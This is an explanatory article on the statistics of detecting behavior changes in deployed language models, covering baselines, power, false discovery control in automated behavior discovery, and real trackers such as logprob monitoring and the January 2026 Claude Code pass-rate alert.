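In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which is enough time for four more waves. An update may come without notice, so a monitor has to build its baseline in advance.

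Another remedy is to flag a change using one set of old answers and confirm it using another. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends this for studies of people, preferably with the two baselines measured on different occasions. If a scan compares the latest wave with the one before, an analyst can confirm the shift against earlier waves. Comparing eight earlier waves with 800 new answers from the new version gives a standard error of 1.7 points and requires no new answers from the old version. This works only if the model didn't change during those eight waves.

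A monitor with only one old wave can split it, using 100 answers for the scan and saving the other 100 for the later estimate. This keeps selection bias out of the later estimate but raises the scan's standard error from 4 points to 4.9.

### The same prompts or new ones

Rerunning the same prompts can't show whether a change extends beyond them, so a monitor also needs to try new prompts about abortion before reporting that a model has become more reluctant to discuss the topic.

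Kaplan used new questions to retest self-interest for this reason. Self-interest fell by 12 points in the retest, which is within the preliminary run's interval of about 7 to 30. Kaplan expected the fall to be somewhat smaller than the first estimate of 18 because of the selection.

Testing on new prompts can confirm the direction of a change even when its size differs. Facchini found that models invested more in founders from elite universities, then tested six models on six startup pitches, five of them new. The models favored these founders in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, but the size of the preference varied across pitches, by a factor of 1.6 for Claude and 2.7 for Mistral's model. A monitor can still report a change that appears only on the original prompts, but only as a change on those prompts.

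New prompts have no baseline unless someone ran them on the old version while it was available. A monitor can prepare by running a reserve set of prompts on each new model version and leaving those prompts out of its scans.

### Changes that the monitor misses

A false alarm usually attracts corrections, but nobody may ever notice a missed change. The chance that a test detects a real change of a given size is its *power*. The smallest change that a test detects 80% of the time is

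smallest detectable change = (bar in standard errors + 0.84) × standard error

For the running example's scan with Bonferroni, the smallest detectable change is (3.83 + 0.84) × 4, or about 19 points. For the two-stage design it is about 11 points, because the loose first test causes nearly all the misses. Kaplan suggests requiring higher power when a miss is the more serious error. Unless the monitor collects more data, raising power to 90% makes the smallest detectable change 1.16 times as large, and raising it to 95% makes it 1.29 times as large.

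Before collecting data, a team can choose the smallest change worth reporting and calculate how many answers it needs to detect it. If the rate is near 20% and the team runs a single test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, detecting a 10-point change takes about 250 answers per wave, a 5-point change about 1,000, and a 2-point change about 6,300. Rare behaviors also need large samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

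Many studies are far too small to detect differences reliably. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, calculates that an audit with five repeats of each question would detect even a large difference only 15 to 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 15 to 25 repeats.

Repeats eventually stop helping, though. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), LLMs revised the software around them in 27 separate runs. The smallest average gain the study could reliably detect was about 6.4 points. Repeating each evaluation without limit would lower that only to about 5.9, because the runs themselves differed. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have added $145,000, while three repeats of only the first and last versions would have cost $28,000. For a monitor, the number of different prompts sets the equivalent limit.

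Combining results can reveal changes that are too small to detect separately. Suppose an update raises a model's refusal rate by 4 percentage points on all ten of the monitor's topics. A Bonferroni-corrected test of 400 combinations has about a 0.2% chance of detecting the rise on any one topic. The average over ten topics has a standard error of only 1.3 points, so a Bonferroni-corrected test of the monitor's 40 such averages detects the rise nearly half the time. Facchini found a similar pattern in GPT-4.1 after a year under the same name. None of nine effects changed enough to pass a corrected test on its own, but a joint test of all nine gave a p-value of 0.005.

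### How large an undetected change could be

A result of "no significant change" is weak evidence that nothing changed if the test could easily have missed a change. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after training across 4,848 pairs of question and training method, and flagged 32 pairs after correction. It warns that the remaining results don't prove equal performance, because 32 attempts per question can be too few to detect small changes.

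Unlike a standard significance test, an *equivalence test* starts by assuming that the change is at least as large as a chosen margin, such as 5 points. The analyst concludes that the change is smaller only if the data rule out both a rise and a fall of that size, which requires the 90% interval to lie entirely within the margin. In the running example, even a measured shift of zero fails this test, because its interval runs from −6.6 to +6.6 points. For an unchanged model to pass 80% of the time, the monitor would need about 1,100 answers per wave.

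The margin can be hard to justify, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that its data support. For a shift d, this is

|d| + 1.645 × standard error

An observed 1-point shift rules out changes larger than 7.6 points in the scan and larger than 4.3 points in a retest with 800 answers per version. These limits apply to one combination at a time. If a single combination among the 400 had truly risen by 10 points, the Bonferroni correction would miss it in 91% of scans, so a wave without a headline does not show that every model stayed the same.

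A change can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on puzzles in English and Korean. Four showed a significant difference between the languages, but none of those differences exceeded 4.8 points, well within the study's 10-point margin. Richter and colleagues included a tolerance in their betting test for the same reason.

An equivalence result applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan could rule out a change of more than 3 points in one retrained model with reasoning on, although the same model had fallen by 30 points with reasoning off.

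### Thresholds based on costs

Because a false alarm in the scan only leads to a retest, the scan's threshold can be set to limit missed changes, and the retest's threshold to limit false alarms. *Feature Screening in Large Scale Cluster Analysis* (2017) describes a method by the statisticians Cai and Sun that sets its two thresholds this way.

Suppose an answer costs 5 cents, roughly what AI Watchman paid for GPT-5. A retest with 1,600 answers then costs $80. The chance that a shift is real depends on its size and on how many real changes there are, so the price of finding one varies enormously:

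| Shift in the scan | Retests per real change, if 20 rose by 10 points | Cost | Retests per real change, if one did | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 39 | $3,100 | 800 | $64,000 |
| 8 points | 7 | $550 | 120 | $9,900 |
| 10 points | 2.7 | $210 | 36 | $2,900 |
| 12 points | 1.5 | $120 | 11 | $880 |

A team that values catching a change in an ordinary behavior at $1,000 should retest shifts of about 7 points or more when 20 changes are real, and about 12 points or more when only one is. The team might value catching a change in a dangerous behavior, such as helping with a cyberattack, at $10,000, which would lower the thresholds to about 3 and 8 points. Each tenfold increase in the value of a catch lowers the threshold by about 3.7 points.

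A shift in a severe behavior can therefore be worth retesting even if it is probably noise. The cost stays manageable only if the list of severe behaviors is short. A 3-point threshold flags about 45% of unchanged combinations, so applying it to ten combinations would mean four or five retests per wave, costing about $350, while applying it to all 400 would mean about 180 retests.

The severity of a change is a weaker reason to publish without confirmation, because a false report that a model has started helping attackers does more harm than a false report about its tone. If a retest will take days and the possible harm is immediate, the monitor can privately warn the company in the meantime and tell it that the result is unconfirmed.

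### What a report of a change should state

Readers can judge a reported change only if they know how the monitor found it. For the largest shift in a busy wave, a sound report might contain the following:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the monitor scanned | 400 combinations: 8 models, 10 prompt sets and 5 metrics |
| How it selected this change | The largest of 400 shifts. The monitor retested all 33 that passed a 5% test |
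| Raw size | A rise of 17.5 points, with a global p-value of 0.5% |
| Size corrected for selection | About 15 points, assuming that 95% of combinations didn't change |
| Retest on the same prompts | A rise of 10.5 points (95% interval 6.6 to 14.4), from 800 fresh answers per version |
| Retest on new prompts | A rise of 7 points (95% interval 2 to 12) |
| What the scan could miss | Changes smaller than about 11 points, more than 20% of the time |
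| Versions and settings | Exact model names, dates, judge, and whether the model reasoned before answering |

The headline should use the 10.5 points from the retest, not the 17.5 points that drew attention to the change. Facchini recommends that providers identify the exact model version in every response, which would let a monitor record it for each answer. If the old version was no longer available, the report should say so, give the number of old answers behind the comparison, and call the change unconfirmed unless some of those answers were not used to select the change.

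## When an AI model proposes the behavior changes

A fixed list of metrics can only reveal changes that somebody thought to measure. If a model started bringing politics into its answers about cooking, a monitor that tracks refusals and factual errors could miss it. Some systems therefore give a language model a batch of answers from two models and ask it to describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests this approach and finds it useful for noticing broad differences, such as a change in tone or answer length. The approach needs only the answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

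Bonferroni and similar corrections don't work when a language model proposes the behavior changes, because they depend on knowing the number of tests. A model that reads forty answers and writes one sentence has nominally run one test, but it could have written about any difference that happened to stand out.

Suppose the proposing model reads 20 answers from each of two identical models and can notice features that each appear in half of all answers, such as a closing question or a mention of a number. For one feature chosen in advance, a gap of at least ten answers (such as 15 against 5) occurs by chance about once in 450 comparisons. If the proposing model can notice 100 independent features, the chance that at least one has such a gap is 20%, and with 1,000 features it is 89%. Nobody knows how many features a language model can notice, so this is an extreme case of the forking paths that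 Gelman and Loken described.

The remedy is to test each finished description on answers to prompts that the language model hasn't seen. If a 15-to-5 gap was luck, it probably won't reappear in the new answers. Each description also counts as only one test, however many others the language model could have written, so a system that proposes 50 descriptions needs to correct for only 50 tests. The new answers have to come from different prompts. Otherwise, the language model could base a description on an oddity in how the models respond to one prompt, and the same oddity could then count as evidence for that description.

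### Describing the difference between two models

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a system that compares an original model with a modified copy. It works like this:

1. Sort the prompts into groups on similar topics. The researchers used 135 categories of statements about personality and values (Persona), 50 groups of sentence openings from Wikipedia (BOLD) and 15 groups of questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).
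2. Send every prompt to both models with the same sampling settings, so that different questions can't explain different answers.
3. For each group, show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model and ask for a short description of how their content differs.
4. Give a second language model, Qwen3-Next, the description and one answer to a held-out prompt, without revealing which model wrote the answer. Ask for a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the original model. Repeat this for 80 to 400 answers, half from each model.
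5. Use a *Mann–Whitney test*, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, to check whether the original model's answers tend to score higher.
6. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to all the descriptions from one collection of prompts.

The test result corresponds to the *AUC*, which is the chance that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the modified one, with ties counting as half. A useless description has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. With N answers in total, the standard error for a useless description is about 1/√(3N), or 0.053 for 120 answers.

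A description can pass with a fairly low AUC when many others pass too. With 135 descriptions and 120 answers for each, a single real difference would need an AUC of about 0.68 to pass. In one comparison, 108 of the 135 passed, which raised the last Benjamini–Hochberg threshold to a p-value of 4%. The weakest description that passed had an AUC of about 0.59, only slightly better than guessing. Passing is evidence that the models differ, but the difference may be small.

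The procedure costs about 9 cents per description. Instead of holding out prompts, an analyst could use all the answers in the search and rerun the whole system on shuffled answers, as the Westfall–Young method does with a fixed list. For 135 descriptions, even 1,000 shuffles would cost about $12,000. Holding out prompts is far cheaper, but it requires many prompts, and the running example has only ten per set, which is too few to divide.

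### Finding known and unknown changes

To check whether the system could find a known change, Pope and colleagues told a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Buddhist, a narcissist or someone interested in art. They tested 36 personas four times each, using prompts about the other 35. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed, with an average AUC of 0.94. In each of the 144 runs, another language model judged that at least one description identified the persona. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers about as often as the two researchers' judgments matched each other.

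Nearly all of the descriptions passed, but only about 65% identified the persona. The rest usually described related but less specific traits. A description can therefore help to distinguish two models without correctly explaining the change. The identification rate varied widely between personas, with 88% for wanting to influence the world but 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing that view. Since the persona instructions could affect almost every answer, the test is weak evidence of how well the system detects subtle changes.

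The researchers then studied three real modifications. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed, over three runs:

| Modification | Personality and values, of 135 | Sentence openings, of 50 | Misconceptions, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Llama 3 8B, with ten facts edited | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

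Training on another model's reasoning caused the broadest change. The new model stayed on topic, reasoned step by step and more often pointed out that it was an AI. It was also more likely to reject harmful ideas, which was less expected.

The edited model is the best argument for an open-ended search. One of the ten edits inserted the claim that a man named Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. The edited model then began to bring Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union into unrelated answers, for instance by describing entertainers as political exiles or prisoners. It also turned ordinary questions into questionnaires with rating scales. A conventional test of the model's yes-or-no answers to the personality statements showed an average change of only about 1.5 percentage points, so a monitor that tracked only those answers would have detected almost nothing.

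The model trained to forget Harry Potter left sentences unfinished and gave vague or incorrect facts more often. None of the descriptions that passed mentioned Harry Potter, so the training seems to have affected other knowledge as well. The effect was mild, with an AUC of at most 0.644.

### When there is no difference to find

A language model asked to describe a difference will usually describe one, whether or not it exists. For the Harry Potter model, GPT-5 wrote 135 descriptions from the personality prompts in each of three runs, and none of the 405 passed. About 20 would have passed an uncorrected 5% test even if all of them were useless.

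Pope and colleagues conclude that their system doesn't report false differences when a change is absent or unrelated to the prompts. The result supports this, but it doesn't come from a null test, because the two models were not identical. A single real difference needed an AUC of about 0.6 to pass, so the system could have missed weaker ones.

The number of descriptions that pass also depends on the judge. For the edited model, an average of 29 descriptions per prompt collection passed with Qwen3-Next as the judge, compared with 17 for GPT-5-nano and 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All three judges found the most differences for the reasoning model and the fewest for the Harry Potter model.

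Held-out prompts protect against chance patterns, but not against a disturbance that affects a whole wave. If a server cut off replies in the second wave, a description such as "the new version leaves answers incomplete" would pass easily, even though the model hadn't changed.

Passing the test also doesn't confirm every part of a description. According to one description, the original Llama model made contradictory claims and sometimes endorsed problematic statements, while the retrained one reasoned step by step. A judge could tell the two models apart by the step-by-step reasoning alone, so the description might pass even if the part about problematic statements were wrong. A language model also groups the descriptions into themes for the system's final report, and nothing tests those themes. Before publishing one of these claims, a monitor should state it separately and test it on new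 prompts.

### How often unguarded investigators are wrong

Many AI investigators don't test their findings on held-out prompts. Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how many of the patterns these systems report are false. They define *behavior discovery* as a task in which an investigator can send a limited number of prompts to a model and must return a list of behavior patterns. Each pattern has a null hypothesis that the model doesn't have it, such as "when the model summarizes a famous novel, it writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time". Rejecting the null hypothesis counts as a discovery. The researchers warn that an automated system may mistake a single example, such as one long summary, for evidence of a pattern.

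They used five tasks. The investigators looked for:

- dishes for which a model's recipe is longer in French than in English
- subjects on which a model states disputed claims without any hedging words
- situations in which an image model draws orange cats unusually often
- activities for which it draws right-handed people unusually often
- visual patterns that a model can or can't complete as a mirror image

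The false discovery rates of 40% to 95% mentioned earlier come from five unguarded methods, which reported patterns on the basis of observed rates or a language model's judgment. The averages differ between text and image tasks:

| Method | How it investigates | False discovery rate, text | False discovery rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Asks the model to describe its own behavior | 93% | 67% |
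| Uniform probing | Spreads prompts evenly over fixed categories | 70% | 67% |
| Repeated-sample probing | Covers fewer categories but repeats each prompt | 63% | 59% |
| Adaptive red teaming | Uses earlier answers to choose unusual or adversarial prompts | 45% | 51% |
| Investigator agent | Keeps a log of every answer and uses it to plan the next prompts | 27% | 53% |

Asking the model about itself gave the worst results on text, and it can also fail badly on images. In one case, self-report led to the claim that an image model's accuracy on mirror images would drop well below 90% for complex patterns or dark backgrounds, but the model completed 99 out of 100 correctly.

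The rate depends heavily on which model investigates. For adaptive red teaming on the recipe task, it was 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 75% with GPT-4o and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was reversed for the investigator agent, at 19% with Gemini, 31% with GPT-4o and 45% with Claude. No single figure describes how reliable AI investigators are, and newer models may do better or worse.

### Estimating the false share by replication

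Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each discovery, because there is no complete list of a model's behaviors to check it against. A fresh agent received the description of the discovery but none of the earlier evidence, then wrote 100 new prompts and ran a statistical test. They told the agent to try to disprove the claim as well as support it.

The simplest estimate of the false share is the proportion of discoveries with a replication p-value above 0.05. However, this counts a real but weak pattern as false whenever 100 prompts are too few to confirm it. The researchers' main estimate applies Storey's method to the replication p-values:

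estimated false share = 2 × (share of discoveries with a p-value above 0.5)

Patterns that arise by chance have p-values below 0.5 as often as above it, so if two out of ten discoveries have p-values above 0.5, about four are probably false. For the investigator agent on text tasks, this method gives the 27% in the table, and the simpler method gives 38%.

Storey's method can also overestimate the false share. If the truth is clearly the opposite of a claim, the p-value is close to 1 every time, so the formula counts one false discovery as two. This probably explains why Storey's method gives 100% for self-report on the hedging task, where the simpler method gives 81%. The two estimates mostly agree on average.

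Most of the unguarded methods reported only seven to nine patterns per run, which is too few for a reliable estimate from one list. The researchers averaged over many runs, and a monitor could similarly pool a year's retests to estimate what share of its reported changes are false. If it retested 60 reported changes and 9 had p-values above 0.5, about 18 of the 60 would probably be false.

### The e-BH rule

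To guard against false alarms, Madras and colleagues set aside half of each investigator's prompts to test its findings. They used e-values, the measure of evidence used in the betting tests, to choose which findings to keep.

The rule comes from Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, who call it *e-BH* because it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adapted for e-values. It sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest and compares the one at rank k with K/(k × α), where α is the target false discovery rate. It then finds the last e-value that reaches its threshold and reports that one and all the larger ones. Here are the five largest of ten invented e-values, with a target of 10%:

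| Rank | e-value | Threshold | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | yes |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | yes |
| 4 | 12 | 25 | no |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | no |

The other five are smaller than 3 and also fail. As in the ordinary procedure, the second entry stays on the list because the third one passes.

The proof starts with the false share. If the list has k entries, each false one adds 1/k to that share. A false entry must have an e-value E of at least K/(k × α) to be on the list, so 1/k is at most α × E/K. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false hypotheses. There are at most K of these, and each has an average e-value of at most 1, so the average false share is at most α.

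This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on each other. That makes e-BH suitable for AI investigators, which often propose overlapping patterns, such as one about soups and another about stews.

The e-BH procedure has lower power than ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg. A p-value p can be converted to an e-value with a formula such as 0.5/√p, but the conversion loses much of the evidence. A p-value of 0.001 becomes an e-value of only 16. To reach the first threshold of 100, a finding needs a p-value of 0.000025, whereas ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg would accept 0.01. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below its target, and that e-BH misses real discoveries as a result. Madras and colleagues reduced this loss by scaling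 up the e-values, which is possible when analysts know how the e-values behave for false hypotheses.

On text tasks, the guard reduced the investigator agent's false discovery rate from 27% to 2%. It also reduced the number of discoveries that replicated from 4.0 to 3.0 per run, a smaller loss than the 36% average across all methods and tasks. On image tasks, the methods still had false discovery rates of 7% to 19%, some of them above the 10% target. The researchers suspect that some of the image hypotheses weren't precise enough to test properly.

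### Adapting to the number of hypotheses

An analyst has to choose K for e-BH before the search begins. The recipe task allowed 900 prompts in batches of 30, so an investigator could test at most 30 hypotheses. If it spent several batches on each promising hypothesis and tested only ten, thresholds based on K = 30 would be three times higher than necessary.

Using the actual count of ten isn't always valid, though. Suppose an investigator stops as soon as a false hypothesis gets a high e-value by luck, but otherwise tests twenty more. Stopping early keeps the count small, and therefore the threshold low, in the cases where a false hypothesis has a high e-value. This makes false alarms more likely.

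The researchers' own method, DISCO, prevents this by limiting what the investigator can learn from the results. In each round:

1. A language model chooses an earlier hypothesis to test further or proposes a new one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, an agent fixes the statistical test, the comparison rate and the direction before collecting any answers.
3. A separate language model writes a new batch of prompts without seeing earlier answers.
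4. A program tests the answers, converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the hypothesis's running total.
5. The program *freezes* a hypothesis, which means it can't be tested again, when its total reaches 50 or after three batches. It also drops a hypothesis if its total falls below 0.99.

*Binning* restricts the choice in step 1. The language model sees only whether the evidence for each hypothesis is weak, moderate or strong, and never the exact total or the answers. Two false hypotheses in the same bin therefore have the same influence on what happens next, even if one was luckier. With this restriction, e-BH can use the number of hypotheses actually tested, with a small adjustment:

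false discovery rate ≤ α × ε + δ

Here ε is the average e-value of false hypotheses that stay below 50, and δ is an upper limit on the chance that any false hypothesis reaches 50. Both come from simulations. In the experiments δ averaged about 3%, so the 10% guarantee held with about 97% probability. A second version gives the language model the exact totals and the answers, but its guarantee can become much weaker if a total comes close to 50.

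Averaged over both versions, DISCO made 7.1 discoveries per run that replicated on text tasks and 6.9 on image tasks. A similar method with a fixed K made 4.4 and 4.1. The estimated false discovery rate was about 1% or less for both. DISCO also made more true discoveries than any of the unguarded methods, the best of which averaged about 4. An investigator can control false discoveries without finding less if it drops weak ideas early and uses its prompts on promising ones. But the counts don't measure how interesting or varied the discoveries were.

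A simpler rule, which reports any hypothesis whose running total passes 10, did about as well on these tasks. But when Madras and colleagues simulated a search in which real patterns were rare, the simpler rule's false discovery rate exceeded the target, while DISCO's did not. Monitoring in a quiet period is more like that simulation than like these tasks, because few models have changed.

For a single important claim, a monitor could use the method in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025). AI agents derive narrower predictions from the claim, test them one by one and multiply the e-values until the evidence is strong enough. This limits the chance of wrongly confirming that one claim, rather than the proportion of false claims in a list. It works only if every narrower prediction is false whenever the main claim is false, and the method relies on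 a language model to ensure this.

### Errors that replication can miss

A finding can replicate and still mislead readers, depending on the rate it is tested against. In the recipe task, English recipes were usually longer, so a dish counted as a discovery if the French recipe was longer in significantly more than 10% of comparisons. A dish whose French recipe was longer in a quarter of comparisons could pass, but the headline "the model writes longer recipes in French" would be wrong for most of that dish's comparisons.

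Vague descriptions are also a problem because almost any set of answers can seem to fit them. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests ways of finding behaviors that researchers have hidden in models, uses a language model to discount evidence that is too generic or fits many behaviors. Madras and colleagues instead told their investigators to include a measurement method and a comparison rate in each hypothesis, and rejected hypotheses without enough detail.

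Replication also can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. If a judge mistakes polite answers for uncertain ones, an investigator might report that a model is less certain about medicine, and a replication with the same judge would confirm it. Madras and colleagues used the same model for discovery and verification, so their false discovery rates may be too low. The very low rate for Claude on the recipe task could partly reflect how Claude designed its own checks. Programs scored the recipe, hedging and mirror-image tasks, so labeling errors are less of a concern there than for cats and handedness. A monitor can check for shared errors by having people or a different judge label some of the answers.

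Replication also doesn't show that a finding applies to all kinds of prompts. The damage from making a model forget Harry Potter appeared almost entirely in one of three prompt collections. Madras and colleagues warn that the patterns they found may not hold for prompts written differently.

Researchers with access to models' internal workings have a similar problem when they compare two models by looking for *features*, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, warns that the methods can wrongly identify a feature as belonging to only one model. It recommends treating such features as hypotheses to test.

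The measured rates of 40% to 95% are for patterns within one model, such as a difference between its French and English recipes. An investigator can use the same methods to look for changes over time by comparing two versions in each hypothesis and sending every prompt to both. The error rates may be quite different, because a model has many real patterns to find but may not have changed between waves. If it hasn't changed, every change that an investigator without safeguards reports is a false alarm.

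## What trackers of deployed models have flagged

Several teams monitor commercial AI models and publish what they find. In a few cases the model's developer later said what had happened, so the alarms can be compared with known events.

### Tracking token probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) collected the largest record, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the one-letter prompt "x" to *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model as served by one company), asked for one token back, and recorded the *logprobs*, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its 5 to 20 most likely next tokens. About 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, supply logprobs.

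Like answers at temperature zero, logprobs vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages:

S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the average logprobs of token i in the old and new samples, and n is the number of tokens that appeared in either. Shuffling the samples between the two groups many times gives a p-value.

To test the method, the researchers modified five small open models in 58 ways each, for instance by training them on a few more conversations or deleting some of their weights. The method's average AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compared longer answers. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year with the method, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the longer-answer test.

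They then checked 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. Together this makes 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hours. Each hour, a program compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. If no endpoint had ever changed, an ordinary significance test would have produced roughly this many false alarms:

| Significance level | One check per hour | One check per day |
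|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,750 | 780 |
| 0.1% | 375 | 16 |

Consecutive hourly checks share nearly all their samples, so their alarms would come in runs, and the number of separate episodes would fall between the two columns. The true numbers would probably be higher, because shuffling hourly samples doesn't account for day-to-day changes in load and hardware.

The researchers used a much higher threshold, flagging a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeded 1.0. This left 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

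Twelve standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation came from the last 100 hourly values, which overlap so much that they contain only about four days' worth of independent information. An estimate from four values is sometimes far too small. Assuming a bell curve, a 12-deviation rise would occur by chance roughly once in a thousand comparisons, which is enough for a dozen or so false alarms in a record this long. The second condition, that S exceed 1.0, probably gives more protection, because it requires the typical token on the list to become about 2.7 times more or less likely.

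No company confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked some of them about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius also said it makes changes regularly, which makes the alarms more plausible in general but doesn't confirm any particular one.

A confirmed change to an endpoint might not be a real change in behavior. In one case flagged at the hosting company Chutes, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because someone had made a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using it as a cheap trigger for more thorough tests.

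OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no flagged changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate, they would have had about six, and the chance of none is about 0.3%. But OpenAI is singled out here because it had the longest record without an alarm among ten companies, and accounting for that makes the chance closer to 3%. Small changes could also have gone unflagged, because the threshold for flagging makes the tracker much less sensitive than the laboratory test.

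### Watching for broken ties

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely first token. At temperature zero, most prompts give the same first token every time, but a border input gives different ones because of tiny variations in the server's arithmetic. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the prompt starts giving the same first token every time.

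The method works like this:

1. Send thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that give more than one first token.
2. Collect 50 answers to each of the five as a reference.
3. Every day, collect three new answers to each and compare them with the reference.

The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. If the model is unchanged and k tokens are equally likely, the researchers prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most

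k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reference answers and new answers. Each term limits the chance that one of the k tokens fails to appear in that set. With two tokens, 50 reference answers and three new ones, the limit is 25%, because three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, so this test would have raised about 300 false alarms even with only one prompt per endpoint.

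They used a stricter rule for the real endpoints. For each prompt they calculated the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if each token is equally common in both sets and 1 if the sets have no tokens in common. They flagged an endpoint only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. If an endpoint hasn't changed and a prompt has two equally likely tokens, the distance for that prompt reaches 0.5 only when all three new answers agree. All five prompts would reach 0.5 on the same day about once in a thousand days. If the days are independent, the chance of four such days in a row is about one in a trillion.

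The rule can still flag a server disturbance that lasts four days as a new model. It also misses any fault that a company fixes within three days and any change in the first or last three days of monitoring.

Eight endpoints met this standard. One alarm has a clear explanation. According to its public changelog, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on January 29, 2026. The researchers think two alarms about a DeepSeek model may reflect a similar swap, because Together AI had redirected that model a few days earlier. The evidence is weaker, though, because those two endpoints belong to other companies, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. The other five alarms have no known explanation. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin nevertheless describes the findings from both methods as undisclosed changes, apart from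 the one in the changelog.

### The Claude Code alert of January 2026

A more public alarm came from MarginLab, a website that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 50 software problems a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab built the tracker after Anthropic admitted in September 2025 that faults had made Claude worse. In late January 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over the past month's 655 runs, down from a baseline of 58%, and labeled the drop statistically significant.

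Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News quoted the tracker's description of its method. The tracker treats each run as a random pass or failure, calculates 95% intervals for the daily, weekly and monthly pass rates, and reports a significant difference in any of the three.

If the 58% baseline is exact, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655), or 1.9 points. The z-score is then 2.1 and the p-value is 0.04, so the fall just passes the 5% test. But one forum user pointed out that the method seemed to ignore the baseline's own error, which matters a lot here:

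| Runs behind the baseline | Standard error of the fall | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.9 points | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| 655 | 2.7 points | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 7.2 points | 0.6 | 0.58 |

The baseline would need roughly 6,000 runs, or about four months of testing, for the fall to remain significant.

The formula also doesn't account for pairing, which would strengthen the result. A co-author of SWE-bench, the original version of this kind of test, understood that the tracker used a subset of 50 tasks. If it runs the same 50 every day, the comparison is paired. If differences in the tasks' difficulty also account for half of the variance, then with 655 runs behind the baseline, the standard error falls back to 1.9 points and the z-score rises to about 2.1 again. Determining which figure is closer would require the results for each task.

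The tracker also had several chances to produce a significant result. If nothing has changed and the baseline is exact, the chance that at least one of its three windows is significant on a given day is about 12%. The 655 runs cover about 13 days of testing, over which the daily window alone has a 28% chance of showing at least one significant fall. MarginLab runs a second tracker for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which adds more chances. A significant result in any of these tests could have started the same discussion, so the global p-value is well above 0.04.

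The daily window is also too noisy to be very useful. Its threshold was 14 points, and performance would have to fall by about 20 points to exceed that 80% of the time. In another Hacker News thread, someone who appears to be the tracker's maker called the daily intervals "quite large and not super useful" and said that 50 runs would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices. The SWE-bench co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cost $3,000 to $9,000 at the same prices.

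Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed a fault in the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages the conversation. Anthropic had introduced the fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28.

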